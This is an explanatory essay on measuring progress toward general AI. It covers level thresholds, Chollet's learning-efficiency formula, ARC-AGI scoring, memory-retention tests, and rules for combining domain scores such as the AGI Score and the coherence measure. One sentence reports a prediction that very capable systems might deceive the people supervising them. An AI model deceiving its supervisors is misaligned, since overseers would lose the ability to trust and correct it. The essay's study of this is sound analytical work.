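| Exceptional | 99th percentile | 2 of 10 |
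| Expert | 90th percentile | 5 of 10 |
| Competent | 50th percentile | 8 of 10 |

The system's overall level is the highest one that enough families reach, so it depends on what counts as enough:

- If at least half of the families must reach a level, the system is Expert.
- If more than half must, it is Competent.
- If nine in ten must, it falls below Competent.

Levels of AGI doesn't specify the required share of tasks. Morris and colleagues refer to performance on "most" tasks and to passing "the majority" of a benchmark, which suggests more than half. But they also expect the share to be very high, though they hesitate to set a rule such as 90%. This system is Competent only under the first reading, which matters because they place several earlier definitions of AGI at the Competent level.

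If the system slipped from the 90th percentile to the 89th in the one family where it scored 90th, it would lose its Expert rating under the "at least half" rule. The rating also depends on how the evaluator groups tasks. If the evaluator split one of the families at the 99th percentile into two, say essays and letters, and the system did equally well on both, six of 11 families would be at Expert level. The system would then be Expert even under the "more than half" rule, although its abilities hadn't changed.

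A share also treats all families as interchangeable. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a system must always pass some tasks, such as metacognitive ones. Their description of general systems includes learning new skills, so if that were the family at the 5th percentile, it would be odd to call the system general. An evaluator could set a minimum for a few essential families and a required share for the rest.

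The OECD's scales have a similar ambiguity. Its overview requires an AI system to have "most aspects" of a level, while its methods chapter describes a rating as covering "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. Language models received level 3 for language in 2024 even though they invented facts, reasoned unreliably and couldn't learn as they went along. If level 3 had required every aspect, they would have stayed at level 2.

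### The comparison with self-driving cars

The driving-automation standard that inspired Levels of AGI comes from SAE International, an engineering association. Its six levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. At level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. At level 4, the car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions.

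The SAE levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives. A cautious level 2 car with an attentive driver may have fewer accidents than a level 4 car that drives badly. The SAE standard is therefore a closer model for the autonomy scale in Levels of AGI than for its performance scale. Levels 4 and 5 differ in breadth rather than responsibility, since neither needs a driver but only level 5 works everywhere.

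Levels also suit driving better than general intelligence because driving is one activity with a clear purpose. Regulators can ask whether a person has to watch the road, and the answer affects who is to blame for a crash. An AGI level summarises thousands of activities, from proving theorems to comforting a friend, so a regulator who knew only the level wouldn't know which activities the system did badly.

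### Do levels imply a single path?

Systems at the same level can have different abilities, and systems may develop in different orders, although numbered levels can suggest otherwise. In the OECD's ratings for social interaction, for example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and Aibo, Sony's robot dog, were both at level 2. GPT-4o remembered social information well but had no body and limited social perception. Aibo had a body and basic perception but was much worse at solving problems.

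The order in which a system gains its abilities can also affect safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes skilled at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. It could have the same overall level as one that developed in the opposite order, but it would be more dangerous.

Levels within a single ability are easier to defend, because each one can build on the last, but the thresholds still depend on a guess about what will be hard for AI. The OECD acknowledges that its scales are inconsistent about when AI will stop inventing facts. The language scale and the scale for knowledge, learning and memory put this at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. So level 3 on one scale may be as hard to reach as level 5 on another.

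The main argument for levels, despite these faults, is that governments and companies need to respond to AI before AGI arrives. Morris and colleagues link each level to different risks. Below Expert AGI, they expect most harm to come from people misusing systems, by accident or on purpose. At Expert level, systems make fewer mistakes but could replace many workers. At Exceptional level and above, systems might deceive the people supervising them. A government could use these predictions to plan support for displaced workers before a system reached Expert level, without deciding whether to call the system AGI.

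The OECD already uses its levels in this way. *The OECD AI exposure measure* calculates the gap between AI's levels on the nine scales and the levels each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that involve complex decisions, responsibility and understanding other people. This is useful for planning education even if AGI never arrives. However, combining the scales into a single gap figure assumes that steps on different scales are comparable, which is doubtful when the scales place the same problem at different levels.

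The policy argument therefore supports intermediate levels, but it doesn't require a single scale. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a policy with its own safety levels, based on a model's dangerous abilities and the protective measures they require. Such a level can trigger a specific response because it concerns a specific danger. An average level of general ability is less suited to this because it might rise when a system improves at something unrelated to danger, such as poetry.

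### Grading capability, breadth and autonomy separately

Capability, breadth and autonomy can each change without the others. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any scientist but does nothing else. The chatbots of 2023 could attempt almost any written task but did many badly. A thermostat works unsupervised all winter with almost no capability or breadth. Combining the three in one number requires deciding how much of one makes up for a lack of another, and none of the schemes above includes a method for doing that.

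An evaluator should therefore grade them separately. To separate capability from breadth, the evaluator should publish the number of task families in which the system reaches each performance level. The invented system above would be Competent in eight families out of ten, Expert in five and Exceptional in two. Readers could then decide for themselves what share of families a system must pass to earn a level. A list of results by family would also show where the system was weak or potentially dangerous.

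Autonomy is harder to separate, because the word can refer to what a system is allowed to do or to what it can do without help. The system's owner decides the first, but an evaluator can test the second by varying how much a person helps. Suppose a system completes 80% of bookkeeping tasks correctly when an accountant approves each step, but 45% when it works alone. The 35-point difference measures how much it depends on the accountant. Someone applying OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy, would use the 45%, while a firm that planned to keep its accountant would care more about the 80%.

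## Testing whether a system can learn something new

A level or percentile describes what a system can do when tested, but not how it gained that ability. Suppose a bookkeeping system can handle every tax form in its training data. When the government introduces a new form, a human bookkeeper reads the instructions and gets it right after a few attempts, but the system may keep making mistakes. Developers can't prepare a system for every task it will face, so many frameworks treat the ability to learn as the distinguishing feature of general intelligence.

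Chollet distinguishes the process of learning from the skill it produces. In his terms, an algorithm that trains game-playing networks is an intelligent system, while a trained network that plays one game is only a "skill program". Language models blur this distinction, because a model that no longer changes after training can still work out a strategy for an unfamiliar puzzle during a conversation. A test of learning has to separate strategies the model works out during the test from those it picked up in training.

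### Chollet's formula

In simplified notation, Chollet's formula for how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills is:

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ prob(C) · GD ÷ (P + E)]

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning a particular sequence of practice situations and feedback. The sum covers every curriculum after which the system reaches θ. The other terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E).

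GD, P and E all depend on H, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. Legg and Hutter write this quantity as K in their formula. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, then H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X as input.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before any practice:

P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S)

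A system that starts with the whole solution has P = 1. Irrelevant knowledge, such as French in a chess system, hardly affects P.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, added up over every step t:

E = Σ [H(S | system at t) − H(S | system and data at t)] ÷ H(S)

Information counts as new until the system has learned it. If a system learns what it needs from 10 rounds of practice, another 90 rounds add nothing to its experience. All 100 rounds count as experience for a slower system that needs them.

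Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither practice nor built-in knowledge supplies:

GD = H(S | training solution, initial system) ÷ H(S)

The training solution is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet's text describes GD as the share of S that this program explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, which is what his argument needs. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly.

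In this invented example, three systems reach the same standard at a new puzzle game. The shortest program that plays the game well is 1,000 bits long, and ω and θ are both 1. Systems A and B each start with 200 bits of the solution, and practice can supply another 400. The remaining 400 bits never appear in practice, so GD is 0.4. A learns everything practice can supply in one round. B learns nothing from the first round and needs a second, so its experience comes to 800 bits. The developers of system C built in the whole solution.

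| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A leaderboard of final skill would show a three-way tie. By Chollet's measure, A scores highest and C scores zero, because C had nothing left to learn. These figures assume that each system always reaches the standard. If A had only a 50% chance of getting a curriculum that brought it to the standard, its score would fall to 0.33, below B's.

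Nobody can calculate these figures for a real system. H, like K, is impossible to compute, and the developers of a language model can't say how much of a puzzle's solution the model already contains. The result also depends on which tasks the evaluator includes and how much weight each one gets. Chollet accepts this, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are almost perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest known methods at finding the longest route.

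*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. A mathematician who learns slowly but eventually proves a great theorem seems intelligent without being an efficient learner. Chollet offers his definition as useful for research, not as the only correct one.

### How the ARC-AGI tests apply the definition

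Chollet can't measure priors directly, so he tries to hold them constant. ARC tasks rely only on Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. These include the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that some objects pursue goals, that small quantities can be added, and that spaces have an inside and an outside. The tasks use no words, arrows or familiar pictures.

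Chollet also said that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Language models have far more, so a high ARC score from one is weaker evidence of efficient learning than the same score from a system that started with only Core Knowledge.

| Version | What an item looks like | What the test-taker has to work out | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
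| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells | The rule that turns one grid into the other | 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same format | Several rules that apply in sequence, or symbols that stand for something | 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | A game with several levels and no instructions | What the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it | About 8 minutes for people who finish |

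For years, the methods that improved AI elsewhere worked poorly on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best competition result in 2024 was 53.5%. Models that reason at length before answering then made rapid progress. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

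The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* credits some of this progress to better reasoning but says that training on similar puzzles probably also helped. A developer can have a model invent millions of grid puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, so that few of the private tasks are really new to it. As evidence, the report cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. In Chollet's terms, such training increases a model's priors, so its score shows less about its ability to learn.

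#### Version 3 and its human players

ARC-AGI-3 makes the test-taker gather its own information. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds with one of up to five keys, an undo command or a click on a cell. The game waits for the player, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

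The ARC Prize Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people at a test centre in San Francisco. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and each person had one attempt at a game, with a limit of 30 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. A typical person might not solve them all, since a game could qualify even if eight people failed. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto claims that people reliably score above 90%, but the foundation's human testing doesn't establish that.

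#### Scoring by actions

The version 3 score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needs. Thinking, however long it takes, doesn't count as an action. For each level, h is the human baseline (the upper median among people who finished the level) and a is the system's number of actions:

level score S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. The printed formula squares the cap of 1.15, which would allow a score of 132%, but the report's text gives a maximum of 115%. Squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

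The score for a game with n levels, of which the system finishes the first k, gives later levels more weight:

game score = the smaller of (1 + … + k) ÷ (1 + … + n) and (1·S₁ + … + n·Sₙ) ÷ (1 + … + n)

The final score is the average over all games. Suppose a system finishes three levels of a five-level game. It matches the human baseline on level 1 and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 2 and 3. Its score for that game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%, although it finished 60% of the levels.

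A drawback of the ARC-AGI-3 score is that it counts only actions and leaves out computing. Chollet's 2019 paper also lists computing, time, energy and risk as things a learner might use efficiently. According to ARC Prize, its best run of GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

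#### How fast the scores rose

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the standard harness, at 0.50%. Alberto reports 1.5% for the later Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

A change in the scoring rules explains little of this rise. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of the ten people, which is harder to match than the upper median. It listed Opus 4.6 at 0.25%, while the April revision of the technical report listed it at 0.50%. That doubling is small compared with the increase from 0.50% to 62.7%.

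Reasoning effort affects scores more. On the same harness, Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. People may also need fewer moves if they think longer before each one, but the human testers had a time limit.

Once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. With the harness that preserved more of its reasoning, Astra's best score was 99.9%, and it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its remaining difficulty with the standard harness is therefore probably due more to trouble remembering and understanding a game than to wasted moves.

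ARC Prize said at launch that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it kept to that position when it declined to call Astra AGI. It points out that the games have predictable rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

#### How earlier models failed

A score alone doesn't show what a model failed to learn, but a replay can. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers collected 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They used AI coding assistants to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures:

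1. The models noticed what an action did but didn't work out the wider rule. In one game Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target pattern.
2. They mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.
3. They finished a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from its mistake.

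The last failure shows why a test of learning needs several connected levels. If the test had only one level, Opus 4.7's lucky guess would have counted as success.

Later models recorded more precisely what they had learned. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out its own equations for reflections. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

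#### Learning or seeing?

A model may also fail because it can't make sense of the grid. The ARC-AGI-3 technical report argues that perception isn't the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a custom harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) concludes the opposite, that perception rather than planning determines the results. Its custom agent cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, typically with fewer actions than people took.

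*DiG-bench* (2026) tested this in another way, by rewriting five of the public games as short text strings. The results suggest that visual perception accounts for part of the difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and their logic changed slightly in translation. An evaluator could check more directly by having the system describe a few frames before it plays. If it can't identify which cells form an object, a low score is weak evidence about its ability to learn.

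### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single session. The standard harness lets a model carry its notes from one level of a game to the next, which ARC Prize calls "continual learning", but the model doesn't have to remember anything after the game ends. Chollet's formula has a similar limit because he assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says the formula could be extended to a lifetime of learning.

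An employee who learns the accounting software on Monday can still use it on Friday, while a model may need the same explanation in every new conversation. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from information in the current session, and they argue that a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories, which reflects this weakness. A system can score low on a delayed test because it never took in a new fact or because it took it in and later forgot it. Burnell and colleagues count the first as a failure of learning and the second as a failure of memory.

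To separate the two, an evaluator can test a system both straight after teaching it and again after a delay. For example, a system could learn a new game on Monday, finish the session, and play new levels of the same game the following week. In between, it could learn other games, which would show whether new learning overwrites old. A fresh copy of the system that has never seen the game would play the same levels as a control. The evaluator could then calculate how much effort the earlier learning saves:

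saving = (actions by the fresh copy − actions by the returning system) ÷ actions by the fresh copy

When a system that played a game on Monday returns to it later, its performance can be compared with that of a fresh copy that lacks Monday's experience. If the fresh copy needs 200 actions and the returning system needs 80, the earlier experience has reduced the number of actions by 60%. If both need 200, the returning system has retained nothing useful from Monday, even if it played well that day.

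The evaluator must also decide what kinds of memory to allow. Burnell and colleagues care about how well a system keeps track of information, not where it stores that information, so a file of notes could count as memory, and people keep notes too. But if the company's engineers retrain the model on Monday's games, the result partly measures the engineers' work. The evaluator should therefore report whether the system kept its own notes, updated itself or had help.

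### Artificial worlds with unknown rules

An invented world gives an evaluator more control over what a system knows in advance. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) describes proposals to place a system in a simulated world where it has to discover cause and effect to survive. Bugaj and Goertzel proposed a related idea, the AGI Preschool, in 2009. The system would develop through interactive lessons, somewhat as a child does, and evaluators would assess it while it learned. ARC-AGI-3 is a much more limited version of the same approach that uses short puzzles.

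A world described as new may not be, so ARC-AGI-3 checked its games for novelty by comparing them in pairs. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. ARC-AGI-3 also ran agents that acted at random and rejected levels they solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, though introductory levels could be easier.

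DiG-bench, a set of text-based discovery games, also tests whether models can win when they know the rules. A system that wins with the rules but loses without them is probably bad at discovering them, while one that loses either way may be bad at planning. Tests of this kind also need human results for comparison, and the quality of those results varies. *VISTA* (2026) compares AI with people on several game benchmarks. Among these, AI GameStore recruited 106 people online, while GameWorld relied on two computer science graduate students.

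Worlds whose rules a designer can write down are bound to be simpler than the real world. Once developers know the format, they can also generate similar worlds for training, just as they can with grid puzzles.

Hawkins thinks simulated worlds are essential for understanding how to build an AGI, but he prefers to test today's systems on real work while controlling what they have learned. He proposes training a system only on material from before a discovery, then seeing whether it can make an equivalent one. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, because its author combined existing research without doing experiments. He also proposes removing a subject from all the training texts in one language, then having the system write a textbook on it in that language. Both tests are closer to real work than a puzzle game is, but developers would have to train a model from scratch on restricted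 data, which would be expensive.

### Measuring improvement from controlled experience

A test of learning should measure how much a system improves from a known amount of experience, as well as its final score. Suppose two systems both score 80% on a new kind of puzzle after 20 practice rounds, but the first scored 75% before practising and the second scored 10%. Only the second system has shown that it can learn much.

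Simply subtracting the first score from the last would be unfair, however. The system that started at 75% had less room to improve, and going from 75% to 80% may be harder than going from 10% to 15%. Chollet recommends fixing a standard of skill that all the test-takers can reach and comparing how much experience they need to reach it. In practice, an evaluator could do this in five steps:

1. Give every system and person a few items without practice. If a system already does well, replace the task, because it can't show much learning there.
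2. Provide the same instructions, practice rounds and feedback to everyone. Chollet notes that a better sequence of lessons makes a learner look more intelligent, so a system with a better teacher would have an unfair advantage.
3. Count the practice rounds or actions that each test-taker needs to reach the standard, and record those who never reach it.
4. Change some of the rules or situations and test again without further practice, to see whether the skill transfers.
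5. Repeat the test after a delay, in a new session.

Suppose the median person needs 12 practice rounds to reach 80% on a task, and a system needs 9. The system learns this task faster than most people. But if its score falls to 30% when the colours change, it has learned something much narrower than they have. If it needs 9 rounds again the following week, it hasn't kept what it learned.

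## Combining many results into a score or a profile

A broad test produces dozens of separate results, and most readers want to know what they add up to. If a system is excellent at mathematics but forgets everything overnight, someone has to decide how far the mathematics makes up for the forgetting. Testers call it *compensation* when a high result offsets a low one in a total. A university that admits students on their average mark allows compensation, but a driving test with separate theory and practical parts doesn't, because a learner who fails the practical part fails the test even with a perfect theory score.

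### The AGI Scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, adds up a model's points in ten equally weighted domains to get a total, the AGI Score. Points gained in one domain can therefore fully offset points lost in another.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | 4 | 10 |
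| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI Score | 27% | 57% |

Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. GPT-5 gained nothing in speed or in either of the long-term memory domains. On retrieval, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

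These figures describe a model from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released several stronger ones. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The GPT-5 profile is therefore a poor guide to current AI, though it is still a good example for comparing scoring rules.

### How the rule sets the amount of compensation

GPT-5's ten results, as fractions of full marks, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their arithmetic mean is 0.57. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one result is zero. The minimum is also zero.

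If GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage, making its share 0.1 instead of 0, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58% and the geometric mean from 0 to about 49%. Hendrycks and colleagues publish domain scores in whole points, so this is the smallest improvement their table could record. If an assessor were unsure whether GPT-5 deserved the point, the decision to award it or not would change the geometric mean by nearly half the scale.

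The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means. For n results s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the mean there is defined as the limit as p approaches 0, which is the geometric mean. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum.

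If a system has two results, 100% and 25%, its arithmetic mean (p = 1) is 62.5%, its geometric mean (p = 0) is 50%, its harmonic mean (p = −1) is 40%, and its minimum (the limit as p approaches −∞) is 25%. The lower the exponent, the less the strong result helps. At p = 1, ten extra points in any domain raise the score equally. At p = 0, equal proportional gains raise the score equally, so going from 10% to 20% in one domain helps as much as going from 40% to 80% in another. An exponent above 1 gives more weight to the strongest results, and p = 2 would give GPT-5 a score of 65%.

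| Rule | GPT-5 as scored | GPT-5 with one point for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 54% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 37% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% |

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt the arithmetic mean. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power, which supports using a low exponent. They also warn that the total "could be misleading", since a system could score 90% while scoring zero on memory storage and be badly impaired by amnesia. They provide the AGI Score for convenience and recommend reporting the whole profile alongside it.

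### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the arithmetic mean hides gaps. But the minimum ignores all progress outside the weakest domain. Rather than pick one exponent, Fourati averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

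The integral is the area under the curve of M(p) plotted against p. A system with equal results everywhere has a flat curve, so its coherence score equals its arithmetic mean. An uneven system's curve drops as p falls, which lowers its score. GPT-4 has a coherence score of 7% and GPT-5 has 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58% in Fourati's paper. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's current AGI Score.

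Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth so that the formula works for negative exponents. The paper lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16%, although its true value is zero, and a floor of one billionth would have made it about 8%. The coherence score depends much less on the floor, and for the current profile it is about 23% with the floor and 22% without it.

The range of exponents matters far more. A single zero score makes the average zero for any exponent of zero or below. GPT-5 has a zero score, so half of Fourati's range adds nothing to its result. Averaging over exponents from 0 to 1 instead would give about 43%. By choosing the endpoints, the evaluator still decides how much high scores can compensate for low ones.

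The coherence score also penalizes a single gap heavily. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth, say memory, would score below 40% and rank behind one that scored 40% in everything. Some people may accept that ranking because they think a mind without memory isn't general. But for most practical purposes the first system would be far more capable, and its owner could partly make up for the missing memory by keeping notes for it.

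Fourati supports the measure by comparing its scores with benchmark results. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and two near matches could easily be coincidence.

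#### The test on 17 benchmarks

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks that Google DeepMind had reported for four models from 2025. The benchmarks cover areas such as science, coding, video and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a coherence score of 67%. The table gives the arithmetic and geometric means of the same results.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
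| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap places between the two means because of one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would lead on both means.

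A low exponent is harder to justify here than for the ten domains. In *A Definition of AGI*, full marks represent a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so a zero means the system lacks something such adults have. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, three of the four models scored below 2%, but most adults would also score near zero. If that result ruled out general intelligence, most people would lack it too. Under the geometric mean, the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.5% and GPT-5.1's 1.0% on those problems also counts as much as a difference between 45% and 90% on another benchmark.

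Fourati accepts that any total depends on the tests behind it, and that 17 benchmarks that don't test continual learning or long-term memory can't measure progress towards AGI. An evaluator should put every result on a human scale before using a low exponent.

### Equal and unequal weights

Weights determine how much each domain matters. They are chosen separately from the exponent, which determines how far a strength in one domain can offset a weakness in another. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that even equal weighting is a strong claim, because it implies that speed matters as much to general intelligence as reasoning does.

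The effect of equal weights also depends on how the domains are divided. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the source of the ten domains, usually treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together and averaged GPT-5's two results, the same performance would have given an arithmetic mean of 61% across nine domains, and a geometric mean of 54% instead of zero.

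The skills within each domain aren't weighted equally. Speech recognition is worth 4 of the 10 points for auditory processing, while musical judgement is worth 1. GPT-5 earned all 6 of its auditory points from speech recognition and the quality of its voice. If all five auditory skills had counted equally, it would have scored 33% instead of 60%. Applying the geometric mean within domains as well would reduce seven of GPT-5's ten domain scores to zero. That seems too strict, since a tone-deaf person would also score zero for auditory processing.

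Reynolds proposes giving more weight to abilities that are more central to intelligence:

weight = λ × g + (1 − λ) × s, with λ between 0.6 and 0.9

Here g reflects how strongly an ability goes together with general intelligence in human test results, and s is a judgement about how many other abilities depend on it. Both add up to 1 across the domains. An evaluator would calculate the total for several values of λ and publish the range. Reynolds offers one illustrative set of weights:

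- reasoning 14%
- general knowledge and mathematics 13% each
- working memory, and reading and writing, 12% each
- visual and auditory processing 8% each
- long-term storage and retrieval 7% each
- speed 6%

With these illustrative weights, GPT-5 scores 63.9%, about seven points more than with equal weights. Reynolds's main complaint about equal weights is that they are too lenient towards a system that can't retain anything, but these weights are even more lenient. A system that was perfect except for having no memory storage would score 93% with them, compared with 90% with equal weights.

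The problem comes partly from using human correlations, which reveal little about abilities that all healthy adults share. A machine can excel at mathematics with no memory storage, so the human correlations may not show how much a machine needs that ability. Reynolds acknowledges that the correlations are only a starting point and suggests replacing them with experiments in which researchers weaken one ability in an AI system, such as memory, and measure how far its other abilities fall.

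Until someone does those experiments, an evaluator can at least calculate how much the weights matter. If each domain's weight can range from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's arithmetic mean ranges from 43.5%, when its five weakest domains get the most weight, to 70.5%, when its five strongest do.

### Requiring results to last

Reynolds also objects that the AGI Score measures a system only once. A model might solve 70% of a set of problems today and only 30% of similar ones in a fresh session tomorrow. Reynolds regards intelligence as a cluster of abilities together with the mechanisms that keep them working, and proposes three stability indices, each ranging from 0 to 1.

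The *profile stability index* measures whether a system's strengths stay the same when it is retested. An evaluator repeats the ten-domain test after a delay, with fewer tools, or with reworded questions, and correlates the new profile with the old one. The index is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the average correlation. The correlation would still be perfect if every result halved, so Reynolds says the evaluator must also report how far the average result fell.

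The *durable learning index* measures retention. The evaluator teaches the system some facts and procedures, then tests it immediately and again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The index is the average share of the original score that remains. However, a system that guesses correctly a quarter of the time could get 0.25 without remembering anything, so this test also needs an untaught copy of the system as a control.

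The *error-decay index* measures self-correction over up to five attempts with feedback. If a system's error rate goes from 80% to 50%, 60%, 30% and finally 20%, it has eliminated three quarters of its errors, which gives 0.75. The rate also rose once, by 10 of the 80 points it moved in total, so the index is 0.75 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.66.

Reynolds combines the three scores with a geometric mean, because good self-correction can't fully replace memory. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would get about 0.55, compared with 0.67 from an arithmetic mean. All the figures in the paper are illustrative, so nobody yet knows how real systems would score. Reynolds does predict, in a form that can be tested, that if two systems have similar AGI Scores and their combined stability differs by at least 0.2, the more stable one should do better in real use within six months.

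Repeating the test with fewer tools also helps detect when a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one, which happens before anyone adds up the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For instance, a model with no lasting memory can keep a whole project in its working memory, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last for weeks. A total score can't reveal this workaround, but a sharp drop in performance after the evaluator shortens the working memory can.

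Reynolds also suggests that regulators apply extra monitoring to systems that exceed both 60% on the weighted score and 0.75 on combined stability. Requiring both could work as a condition for calling a system general, but it has a serious flaw as a trigger for oversight, because a system that scored 95% and behaved erratically would escape even the lowest tier.

### DeepMind's profile without a total

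Burnell and colleagues report a system's ten percentiles separately rather than combining them into a total, so nobody has to decide how to weight abilities such as reasoning and memory against each other.

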